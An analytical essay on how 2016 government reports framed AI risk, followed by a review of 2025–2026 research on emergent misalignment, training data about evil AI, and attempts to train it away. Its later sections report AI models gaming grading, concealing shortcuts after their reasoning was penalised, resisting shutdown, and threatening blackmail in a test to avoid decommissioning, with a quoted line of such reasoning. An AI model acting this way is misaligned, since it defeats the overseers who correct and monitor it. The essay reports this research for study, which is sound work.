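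The committee described uncontrollable machines causing havoc without considering what the machines would be trying to do, so its description fits neither the malice account nor the goal account. It traced the fear of such machines to science fiction and "some influential industry leaders", and contrasted it with the hopes of "many researchers" who expected helpful systems designed to operate safely. Russell, a researcher, fits neither side because he shared the fear and also wanted systems designed to operate safely.

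The officials do describe the danger of mistaken goals in another part of the report, where they discuss the open problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A reader could therefore learn that AI might end humanity and that a cleaning robot might game its score without learning that Russell and Bostrom saw these as the same problem on different scales.

The committee concluded that long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the right policies for the near and medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. Either way, it said, the government should deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and invest in research on longer-term capabilities. If that is true, officials don't need to estimate the chance of disaster before choosing those policies.

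The weakness of this argument is the word "almost". Suppose the government has $100 million a year for AI safety. If superintelligence is a fantasy, it might sensibly spend $95 million on present problems and $5 million on long-term research. If the fears are justified, it might split the money equally. Both budgets fund the same two things, but the second gives long-term research ten times as much. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, written after the 2025 AI summit in Paris, also puts urgent risks first, but because resources are limited. That argument is franker about the competition between the two kinds of work.

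The White House argument is stronger if the danger comes from mistaken goals rather than malice. A researcher who stops today's cleaning robot from covering up a mess may learn something that applies to a far more capable machine, but probably nothing about restraining a machine that hates people. The argument still has the same weakness as Pinker's comparison with table saws, because some faults appear only in more capable machines.

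### Watching for milestones

Putting off a decision is safer if someone is watching for signs that it has become urgent. The officials discussed watching for such signs through repeated surveys of experts, prediction markets, and trends in publications and patents. In one survey they cited, 80 per cent of AI researchers thought human-level AI would come eventually, and half gave it at least an even chance of arriving by 2040. The Future of Life Institute reported that a new subcommittee would monitor milestones in AI development.

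Researchers who spoke to the officials disagreed about which milestones to watch for. Some suggested a single system that could handle a wide range of loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that did all the routine housework as well as a person. Others suggested a single method that replaced several specialised ones, or progress on transfer learning, in which a program applies what it learned from one task to new tasks. None of these milestones measures whether a machine has the right goal. Language models made substantial progress on the last two before any robot could do all the housework, so an official watching only for the robot would have noticed that progress late.

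President Obama also relied on early warning. In an interview with *Wired* that MIRI quoted, he said he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats, but he saw "some prudence" in thinking about benchmarks for general intelligence. He thought that if it was three or five decades away, "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and work out what to do. This plan works only if the warning leaves enough time to solve the problem, and nobody knew how long that would take.

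### What the public told the White House

MIRI also published extracts from the public's comments, which show that both explanations of the danger had reached the White House. MIRI chose the extracts for their relevance to safety, so they can't show how common each view was.

Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of "rogue AI" rest on the idea that machines can acquire "a will and consciousness". Searle had made the same mistake, since Bostrom and Russell had not relied on consciousness. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, doubted that "a runaway malevolent AI" was a real possibility and asked officials not to discuss AI in alarming terms. Even Manuel Beltran of Boeing, who thought general AI had "ominous consequences", described the remedy in terms of human feelings, writing that supporters of general AI proposed teaching it to "like" humanity.

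Bostrom's institute at Oxford sent a list of research topics based on the view that the danger of AI comes from mistaken goals. The institute wanted ways to stop a program from taking its objective too literally or resisting interruption, and to keep it behaving well when people seldom check its work. It also wanted programs that could infer what people want even when people are not fully rational. Andrew Critch of MIRI thought machine learning researchers were too inclined to build something and see what happened. He wanted them to learn from computer security, where people attack their own systems to find loopholes.

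Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a society of AI researchers, reported that most of them were sceptical about superintelligence. He opposed curtailing research because of "false perceptions of threat". But he also called for a new, publicly funded discipline of AI safety engineering, and suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could oversee them. Sceptics and those worried about superintelligence therefore wanted much of the same research, which supports the White House's claim about near-term policy. The limits Smith suggested were more restrictive than anything in the extract from Bostrom's institute.

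The White House committee took a view of superintelligence close to Smith's and did not repeat Day's claim about consciousness. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, thought the officials were too calm. They had written that people compared AI to mobile computing, whereas he compared it to the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He could only guess at their motives, but he suspected they knew their comparison was too modest and chose it to avoid alarming the public.

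### The MPs and control of AI

*Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) is a report by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs. The committee had asked the British government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. After the government could not produce one, the MPs opened an inquiry in March. They received 67 written submissions and questioned 12 witnesses.

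The MPs wrote very little about superintelligence. They noted a continuing debate about when general AI would arrive and whether it was possible, then quoted the warning by Hawking and his co-authors against dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction. They named only Hawking in the text and put Russell in a footnote. They did not explain why the scientists were worried before moving on to the difference between AI and robotics.

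The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) lists a joint submission from four organisations concerned with long-term risk, including Bostrom's institute. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at that institute, answered the MPs' questions in May. In their report's chapter on ethics and law, the MPs quoted him on why nobody could fully explain the moves of AlphaGo, the program that had just beaten a champion at the board game Go. They also quoted him on medical privacy and on Britain's lead in studying the implications of AI, but not on superintelligence.

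The MPs treated control mainly as a matter of verification and validation. Engineers usually use "verification" to mean checking that a system meets its specification, and "validation" to mean checking that the specification is what people need. The cleaning robot that tips out its bin would pass verification, because it does what its scoring rule rewards, but it would fail validation. The MPs did not separate the two when they called for methods to ensure that AI was "operating as intended" and did not behave in unwanted ways, "either by accident or maliciously". One of their witnesses, the computer scientist Stephen Muggleton, wanted tests that would identify "precisely where the element of failure was". His advice is good for malfunctions but harder to follow when every part works.

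Scherer had worried about systems that keep learning after they are sold. Innovate UK, a government agency that funds new technology, told the MPs that "no clear paths exist" for checking such systems.

The MPs came closest to the mistaken-goals explanation when they described work by Google DeepMind and Oxford on a "kill switch". The researchers wanted people to be able to interrupt a system repeatedly without the system learning to avoid or manipulate the interruptions. One method is to make the program learn as if no interruption will come. The cleaning robot would then leave the door open, because it would expect fifty-five points for doing so and fifty-three for spending two minutes locking it. The MPs mentioned this research in a paragraph about testing and did not connect it to Hawking's warning.

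### A standing commission

Witnesses disagreed about how soon to regulate. Philip Nelson, who chaired the body representing Britain's research councils, expected that AI would probably need a regulator like the Civil Aviation Authority. The roboticist Alan Winfield argued that people trust airlines partly because they know regulators watch them closely. But techUK, a trade association, warned that regulating too much at that stage could stifle innovation, and Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre, worried about putting "too much red tape" around driverless cars at the wrong time.

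The MPs decided it was too soon for rules covering the whole field. They recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission's members would include lawyers, philosophers, engineers and members of the public. It would set out principles for developing and using AI, and advise the government on "any regulation required on limits to its progression". That phrase could cover a limit on how capable AI may become, which is surprising in a report with so little on superintelligence.

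The four organisations had suggested modelling such a commission on Baroness Warnock's inquiry into the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s. Her inquiry led to a law under which a public authority licenses fertility clinics, so an advisory body can eventually result in strict rules that apply before an activity begins. The MPs' commission would have no power to stop a project while it deliberated, so it would suit a danger that develops slowly, whether the cause is malice or mistaken goals.

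Tania Mathias, the committee's acting chair, suggested the danger was distant by comparing AI with the robots in *Star Wars*. In a statement quoted in Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn*, she said AI had "some way to go" before it resembled them. Her comparison is about what machines can do and doesn't address what would make them dangerous.

### Frankenstein in Brussels

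The European Parliament cannot propose most laws itself, but it can ask the European Commission to do so. Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, drafted such a request for the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, published in May 2016 as *recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. Like other resolutions, it opens with recitals, which begin with "whereas" and give background and reasons. The numbered paragraphs that follow, called operative clauses, make the requests.

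The first recital of Delvaux's report mentions Frankenstein's monster, the myth of Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and the robots of Karel Čapek, the Czech writer who introduced the word "robot". The stories have little in common as warnings. Pygmalion falls in love with his statue, while Čapek's robots rebel and wipe out humanity. In one tale the Golem, a man made of clay, floods a house because nobody tells him to stop fetching water. Delvaux wrote only that people had long "fantasised" about building intelligent machines, and drew no warning from the stories.

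The draft deals with existential risk in a separate recital. It states that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades and that, if people did not prepare, this could challenge their ability to control their own creation and "ensure the survival of the species". The recital cites no source and does not attribute any motive to the machines.

Members changed the text before they voted. In January, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) kept the prediction that AI could surpass people but removed the words about control and survival. The full Parliament adopted the resolution in February by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the final text, still begins with a reference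 to Frankenstein.

| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Stories about artificial beings | First recital | Unchanged |
| AI that surpasses people | Possible within a few decades, with a danger to human survival | Possible in the long term, with no danger named |
| Control | Kill switches, in a model licence for designers | The same, and humans must have control "at all times" |
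| European agency | Create one | Consider designating one |
| Register of advanced robots | Introduce one | Introduce one for categories that need it |
| Liability | Strict liability as the rule | The Commission should decide between strict liability and a "risk management approach" |
| Electronic persons | An option to study | An option to study for "the long run" |

Members removed the draft's reason for worrying about loss of control, but added a stronger demand that people keep control "at all times". They also asked for research into possible long-term risks, which the draft had not specified. Without an explanation of how people might lose control, an official carrying out the demand would have little idea what to check.

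### Asimov's laws as duties for designers

Delvaux's draft quotes Isaac Asimov's four laws of robotics in a footnote, though it gets the title of his story "Runaround" wrong. Under the original three laws, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. A law Asimov added later forbids harm to humanity as a whole.

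The European Parliament's draft applies Asimov's laws to designers, producers and operators "until such time, if ever" that robots become self-aware, because nobody can convert the laws into machine code. Yudkowsky had expected politicians to demand unbreakable laws of this kind for the machines themselves, a mistake the Parliament avoided. But the draft confuses self-awareness with the problem of writing the laws in code. Programmers can't code the first law because nobody can define "harm" precisely enough, and making a robot conscious would not provide a definition. The final resolution drops the condition about self-awareness and applies the laws to people even when robots learn for themselves.

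The laws are also awkward as duties for people. A manufacturer can reasonably promise that a vacuum cleaner will not injure anyone. But if the manufacturer also had to prevent harm "through inaction", it might have to build a vacuum cleaner that calls an ambulance when its owner collapses.

The annexed code of conduct asks engineers to follow the principle that robots should not harm a human. This principle more likely comes from medical ethics than from Asimov's first law, which it resembles, because the draft calls it "non-maleficence" and cites the doctrine "first, do no harm". The code is voluntary and treats "humans, not robots, as the responsible agents", which is consistent with the recital on Asimov. Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU’s draft report on robotics* (2017) considers the code the most important recommendation and criticizes most news reports for leading with legal personhood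 for robots.

### Electronic persons and robot pupils

Personhood is the last of six options in the draft for compensating people whom robots injure. The Commission would study whether the most sophisticated robots could become "electronic persons" that must make good any damage they cause. Vladeck had suggested something similar for driverless cars. A company is already a legal person that can own money and pay damages, though nobody thinks it is conscious. The draft says that a robot's autonomy is "of a purely technological nature".

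Another option on the list would give robots a compensation fund and limit claims for property damage to the amount in it. If a delivery robot with a €50,000 fund destroyed €80,000 worth of stained glass and caused injuries costing €40,000, the glass's owner could recover only €50,000, but the injured person's claim would have no such limit. The arrangement would work the same way whether the robot was hostile or had pursued a badly chosen goal.

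The register would give each robot an individual number, so that a victim could find out who had paid into its fund. The agency would employ regulators and outside experts to monitor robots, identify good standards and recommend rules. Unlike Scherer's agency, it would not certify products in exchange for lower liability. The strictest preventive measure is in the model licence for designers, under which they should get approval from a research ethics committee before testing a robot in a real environment.

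Delvaux could have deleted her first recital, with its references to Frankenstein and the Golem, without changing any of these proposals. The draft's definition of a smart robot requires "a physical support", so a superintelligent program running in a data centre would probably not qualify, although the recital about human survival concerned AI in general. The stories may have influenced this focus on machines with bodies, but the committee had set out to write civil law rules for robotics, and cars and drones are enough to explain it.

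Treating a robot as a person did affect one operative clause. The draft describes training as a robot's "education" and the trainer as its "teacher", and proposes that other parties should bear less responsibility the more autonomous the robot is. On a simple reading, if a robot's own learning accounts for 70 per cent of an accident, the people behind it are responsible for only 30 per cent. This would reward a company for releasing a machine that it understands less well, though the same rule may be fair to the parents of a grown child. Someone who feared mistaken goals would want the company to take more care as the machine became more capable.

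Before the final vote, members of the European Parliament corrected the draft by replacing "teacher" with "trainer" and making the trainer's responsibility increase with the robot's autonomy and the length of its training. They added that, at least for the present, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot".

### The Stanford panel

In September 2016, a panel of seventeen experts, including Brooks, Calo and Etzioni, published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, the first report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. The panel found no reason to think AI was an imminent threat to humankind, because nobody had built machines with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent, and nobody was likely to soon.

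Like Etzioni's earlier argument about autonomy, the panel's argument is weaker against the mistaken-goal account, because a machine's goal can come from people. The goal need not last long either, since the cleaning robot locked the door for the sake of a sixty-minute shift. The panel's word "imminent" was easier to defend, because the machines of 2016 could do little harm on that scale.

The panel's report had little chance to influence the European draft, which came out more than three months earlier. It also had little chance to influence the MPs, who had heard their last witnesses in June and agreed their text on 13 September. The White House officials did cite the report, but in a footnote where they recommended its appendix for a more detailed history of AI.

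The panel's members are more likely than its report to have had an influence. Etzioni opened the White House workshops in May, while the panel was still at work. According to the Future of Life Institute, he argued that there was ample time to deal with general AI later, and many other speakers also put short-term concerns first. The White House committee reached the same conclusion in October. But Smith's comments suggest that many AI researchers already held this view, so Etzioni may have been repeating a common opinion more than spreading his own.

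The panel also thought that regulating AI in general would be misguided, because AI is not one thing and its risks differ from one use to another. The MPs opposed general rules too, but only because they thought it was too soon, and they wanted a commission to monitor when the technology had matured enough for such rules. The panel's objection would still apply to a much more capable AI, unless a single system came to be used for almost everything.

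## Whether machines can acquire human malice, and whether indifference is easy to cure

The officials of 2016 did not explain why a machine would do harm, but sceptics had already given reasons to think it would not. McGinnis, and later Pinker, thought that machines that did not evolve need not share human vices. McGinnis also thought programmers could cure indifference much more easily than malevolence. Nobody could test either claim properly at the time, but experiments on the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 bear on both.

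### Learning from human writing

McGinnis imagined programmers who decide what a machine will value and write it into the code. Companies build today's language models differently. They first pretrain a model on an enormous quantity of human writing, adjusting its internal numbers so that it better predicts each next word. They then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it answers like a helpful assistant. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, each attempt is scored, and training strengthens whatever led to success.

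A language model that predicts text well has to predict all kinds of writers and characters. If the heroine of a novel has just been publicly humiliated, the model has to give revenge a fair probability, because revenge often follows in novels. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2001 that an AI has no inborn reflex to return a punch. That is true of a language model, but its training text describes a great many people who hit back. A machine that never evolved could therefore acquire human vices from what people have written.

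### Bad code and hostile answers

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found evidence that this can happen. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In their controls, summarised in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The apparent reason for writing the insecure code therefore mattered.

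In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI repeated the experiment by training models on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. When a user who needed money quickly asked the model trained on bad car advice for ideas, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Models trained on correct answers did not become misaligned. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so losing that training cannot be the only cause.

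The share of hostile or harmful answers varies widely. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on medical, sports and financial data gave misaligned answers 26.8, 27.3 and 34.5 per cent of the time, respectively, when asked 168 questions eight times each. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) reports rates between 6 and 12.6 per cent for three other models, which had all scored zero before the harmful training.

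The lower figures deserve some suspicion. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) graded one set of answers in several ways for *Position*, a paper about standards of evidence, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent, depending on which AI model did the grading and how they treated borderline scores. They also trained a small model on harmless but unpopular tastes in art and music, and 5.88 per cent of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A rate of 6 per cent may therefore show little more than the effect of odd training data, though a rate of 30 per cent is much harder to explain that way.

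### The villain inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, in this case about 2.1 million. They named one feature the "toxic persona" because it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made such answers rarer, so the feature helps cause the behaviour. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm, so some of the bad advice may be closer to satire than to hatred.

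Wang and colleagues suggested that a model learns many characters during pretraining, and that training on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them. A simplified calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a model gives a malicious character a 1 per cent chance of being the right one to play and a helpful character a 99 per cent chance. The malicious character writes insecure code half the time, and the helpful one does so 1 per cent of the time. After one example of insecure code, the malicious character's chance rises to about 34 per cent, and after two it is about 96 per cent. If the user asked for insecure code in order to teach a class, both characters would write it, and the chances would not change. Real training is more complicated, but the calculation is consistent with the results of the control experiments.

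Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model turns into an evil character. They measured how close each test question was to the harmful training examples in the original model's internal representation. Closer questions later got more evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and data. Models that were only told to play an evil character showed no such pattern. Presenting the same content as computer code instead of advice weakened the effect by about half, on average, across the models and datasets they tested.

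A model that behaves worst on subjects resembling its training is not thoroughly malicious. But developers, or someone who steals a model, could deliberately make one that is more so. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models directly on the words of an evil character. This made the models more strongly and consistently misaligned than training on wrong advice did, and left their general abilities intact.

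### Imitating hostility and having a hostile motive

Someone who agrees with Searle that computers have no real motives can accept every result so far and still say that the models are only acting, much as an actor can play Iago without hating Othello. Hibbard replied to Searle that danger lies in behaviour, and a model with access to a bank's computers could do as much damage as a villain while only playing one. Whether a model is acting still matters for predicting what it will do. An actor stops when the scene ends, but someone with a grudge keeps it in other settings, defends it under questioning and will give something up to act on it.

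Sturgeon and colleagues tested part of this. They had models play historical figures, such as Charles Darwin, and assert those figures' beliefs that are now known to be false. They then used a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity, to estimate how far the model represents a statement as true. On the probe's scale, false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

| Test | Model trained to play a historical figure | Emergently misaligned model |
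|---|---|---|
| Rise in the probe's score for false claims | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Stood by a false claim when challenged | 14.2% | 56% |
| Reasoned from the claim in a later question | 34.5% | 82% |

The misaligned model's probe scores are for statements such as denials of historical atrocities. By these measures, emergent misalignment is more than playing a part. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that the probe may track something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. Even a real change of belief is not a motive, since a model could represent a cruel claim as true without trying to hurt anyone.

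Other results support the view that the hostility is shallow. When Wang and colleagues gave the model they had trained on insecure code 120 examples of secure code, the share of its answers that were misaligned fell to 0.1 per cent. The same number of correct answers about health reduced it to 0.5 per cent. Programming practice would not cure a person of hating humanity. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) also supports the optimists, reporting that leading models play villains badly, especially deceitful and manipulative ones, because their safety training gets in the way.

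None of these experiments measured whether a model would accept a loss to hurt someone, the test that distinguished a malicious cleaning robot from one that was only maximizing points. It is therefore well established that models can imitate hostility, but not that they have a hostile motive.

The two explanations of danger can also combine. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) recounts an experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained a model on real programming tasks where it could score highly by cheating. The model became misaligned more generally. Standard safety training then made it behave well in conversation, but not when it carried out tasks as an agent. When the researchers added documents that broke the association between cheating and being bad, the wider misalignment disappeared. The scoring rule was an ordinary misspecified goal, but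 the hostility came from what the model had learned about the sort of character who cheats.

OpenAI's results were milder. Cheating on programming tasks made its models more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it did not lead them to give malicious answers, as bad advice did.

### Stories about evil AI

McGinnis blamed science fiction for giving people the wrong idea about AI, but such stories may also affect AI itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, raised the possibility that a model trained on writing about dangerous AI might learn that powerful AI systems behave badly, and then behave badly itself. The paper discussed removing such writing from the training data, but noted that this could make models less useful for safety research.

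Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four fairly small models from scratch. One read ordinary web text. Another read the same sort of text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI and of villains like HAL 9000. The other two read ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of invented documents, in which AI systems behaved badly in one case and well in the other. Each test question offered a good action and a bad one. The bad action, such as avoiding a shutdown, would help with many different goals. Only some of the questions covered the same subjects as the invented documents.

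| Training text | Bad choices, matching questions | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories and articles about bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories and articles about good AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would choose badly half the time, so the rise from 45 to 51 per cent is weak evidence that bad examples corrupt a model, particularly as it did not carry over to the other questions. The fall to 9 per cent is much stronger evidence that good examples help. The filter removed serious discussion of AI, which would have included warnings like Bostrom's, along with the fiction, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect comes from stories.

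All four models then received the same fine-tuning and a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained with good examples still did best, at 9 per cent against 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained with added bad examples now also did better than the ordinary one, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to more bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away later.

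In a fictional test by Anthropic, its model Claude reads emails revealing that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some versions of Claude threatened to expose the affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes the reasoning of a model instructed to serve American interests, which wrote that decommissioning "would end my ability to do so". This reasoning matches Bostrom's description of instrumental power-seeking almost exactly.

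Kutasov and colleagues nevertheless think fiction played a part. They think the model treats the emails as the start of a dramatic story and reverts to what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in such stories. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, the model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A different name could easily change which character a model plays, but it should make no difference to a machine that is only calculating how to achieve its goal. A model also misbehaved less after the researchers trained it on invented stories about admirable AIs, none of them specifically about blackmail.

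A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team said the results of the blackmail test were meant to be "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The test shows what a model can do in a situation designed to encourage blackmail, but it is a poor guide to how often models would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers of language models cannot cure indifference by writing a line of code. They reward some behaviour and penalise other behaviour, and hope the model learns what they intended.

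Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case where a model learned something other than what its training was meant to teach. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers a chance to notice a plan to cheat. In one small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent, but signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent over the run.

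Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, a rise in line with the signs of cheating. It would have mentioned 89 at first and 80 at the end, while the number it left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. A developer who read only the reasoning would think the problem had shrunk slightly. Similarly, if the cleaning robot's designers had penalised it for writing "tip out the bin" in its plans, it might have tipped out its bin without writing it down.

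In a similar run, where Google's training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives it as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. It also reports that the finished Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it had tried to game its grading.

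This episode requires only a model that has learned to get points, not a hostile one. *Why do models task game*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro, a Chinese model, gamed a task depended partly on what it believed about oversight, the ability of the grader and the points available for partial success. Gupta and colleagues make a related point about models that resist being switched off. Much of this resistance may come from unclear instructions and a strong incentive to finish the task, rather than from a wish to survive, as some researchers have thought. That explanation makes the models less like the computers in films, but it would hardly reassure someone who holds the goal account.

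### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic's attempts to stop the blackmail show more directly what a cure involves. The company had trained Claude 4's behaviour mostly on conversations. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this training did not prepare the model to use tools and act by itself, so in those situations it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

Researchers first generated thousands of scenarios like those in the test, kept about 10,000 examples in which the AI behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then generated new examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons for behaving well. The rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much of this material.

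Another set of examples worked even better, though it looked nothing like the test. In these, a person faces an ethical dilemma and asks the AI for advice. They produced the same improvement with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude had rewritten each answer to agree more closely with Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave. When the researchers left out that step, misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent.

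Training directly on cases like the test had another disadvantage. The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 received such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very unlike the test. A developer who looked only at the blackmail score would have thought the two models equally safe. Engineers did add safeguards step by step, as Pinker had expected, but a safeguard can stop the behavior that reveals a fault while leaving much of the fault in place.

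The optimists can still cite much of this evidence. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the test, whereas Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of cases. It also reports that the improvements from training on documents about the constitution persisted after later reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most of the Gemini models' safety-related behaviour seems to come from pretraining and fine-tuning on examples. If that holds for other companies' models, developers can influence much of a model's behaviour by choosing the text used to train it. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reported in December that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat on complex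 tasks.

Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they have not tested, and they write that aligning superintelligent AI "is still an unsolved problem". Anthropic achieved the improvement by trying many sets of examples and measuring the results, and cannot fully explain why some worked better than others.

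### What the early writers could have known

McGinnis's first claim was reasonable in 2010. He said only that AI need not have human vices, and someone could still build an AI that learned nothing from human writing. He did not consider a machine that learns by imitating people, but the warnings of Joy, Hawking and Russell did not depend on one either. In March 2016 there was a hint that such a machine could pick up human vices, when Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of launch, after Twitter users had got it to post racist abuse. But Tay was crude, and few people would have taken it for a preview of more capable machines.

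The malice account may therefore describe part of the danger, but this does not vindicate the people who held it in 2000 or 2010. Recent evidence suggests that machines can pick up malice from the many villains in human writing, which is not a reason those people gave. Pinker was probably right that human cruelty has its roots in evolution, but he wrongly assumed that a machine would have to evolve to acquire it.

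McGinnis had less excuse for the second claim, that indifference is easy to cure. No one in 2010 could have predicted Google's training run, but a careful reader of Wiener or Yudkowsky could have seen that most of the work would be "to assure such programming."

McGinnis also expected malevolence to be harder to cure than indifference, but experiments so far suggest the reverse. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI almost eliminated a model's hostile answers with 120 good examples, whereas when Google accidentally penalized a model's reasoning, the model took more shortcuts and mentioned fewer of them. The comparison is not quite fair to McGinnis, because he was thinking of malevolence built deep into a machine, and the OpenAI team removed a shallow kind that they had put there themselves.

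## How far the explanation of the danger decided the policy

Experiments have since cast doubt on McGinnis's belief that programmers can easily make an indifferent AI care about people. But correcting an author's view of the danger changes the policy they proposed only if the policy depended on that view. The table compares the main cases, with a dash where an author expressed no clear view.

| Author | Danger described | Danger attributed to others | Policy favoured | Policy dismissed | Main stated reason |
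|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy, 2000 | Runaway copying, competition, dependence, human malice | – | Relinquishment, inspection, an oath | Liability, technical shields | Knowledge alone is enough to cause mass destruction |
| Posner, 2004 | Robots that kill, cage or enslave people | – | Gathering information | A dedicated effort on robots now | The robots are decades away |
| McGinnis, 2010 | Indifference, briefly | Human malevolence | Grants for friendly AI | Bans and heavy regulation | Nobody could enforce a ban, and rivals would gain |
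| Wilson, 2013 | Many, including mistaken goals | – | A precautionary treaty | National rules alone | Scientists can move abroad |
| Musk, 2014 | A "demon" that people wrongly expect to control | – | Regulatory oversight | – | People may do something foolish |
| Russell, 2014 | Mistaken goals | Machines that become evil, in some weak arguments | Research on aligning AI with human values | Regulation of basic research | It seemed infeasible and misdirected |
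| Pinker, 2015 | Little | A male urge to dominate | Ordinary engineering safeguards | A new moral philosophy for machines | Progress is slow |
| Scherer, 2016 | Indifference, as others described it | – | Voluntary certification in return for lower liability | An agency that can ban systems | A ban could stifle innovation |
| White House committee, 2016 | Uncontrollable machines, with no motive | The same, from fiction and industry leaders | Research and monitoring | Changing policy because of long-term fears | General AI is decades away |
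| MPs, 2016 | Unwanted behaviour | – | A standing commission | Rules for the whole field | It is too soon |

Only McGinnis and Pinker clearly attributed a fear of malice to other people, and both wanted little regulation. Russell, who explained the danger by mistaken goals, did not want to regulate basic research either, so the two cases are weak evidence that misattributing the fear made regulation look unnecessary.

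### Changing only the explanation

We can test whether a policy depended on the explanation of the danger by replacing malice with mistaken goals, keeping the author's other beliefs the same, and checking whether the author's reasons still support the recommendation. This shows how the argument fits together, but not why the author held it. An author who already disliked regulation, for example, might have chosen to answer the silliest version of the worry because it was the easiest to rebut.

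The case against a ban does not depend on whether the danger comes from malice or mistaken goals. McGinnis called relinquishment and regulation "infeasible" for reasons that apply in either case, such as the difficulty of verifying a treaty. Joy's case for relinquishment is also independent of the explanation, since it never required hostile robots.

The test changes how much a government should spend and how soon. McGinnis's modest programme would look too small, and Pinker would have to rely on his claim that engineers will have time to add safeguards.

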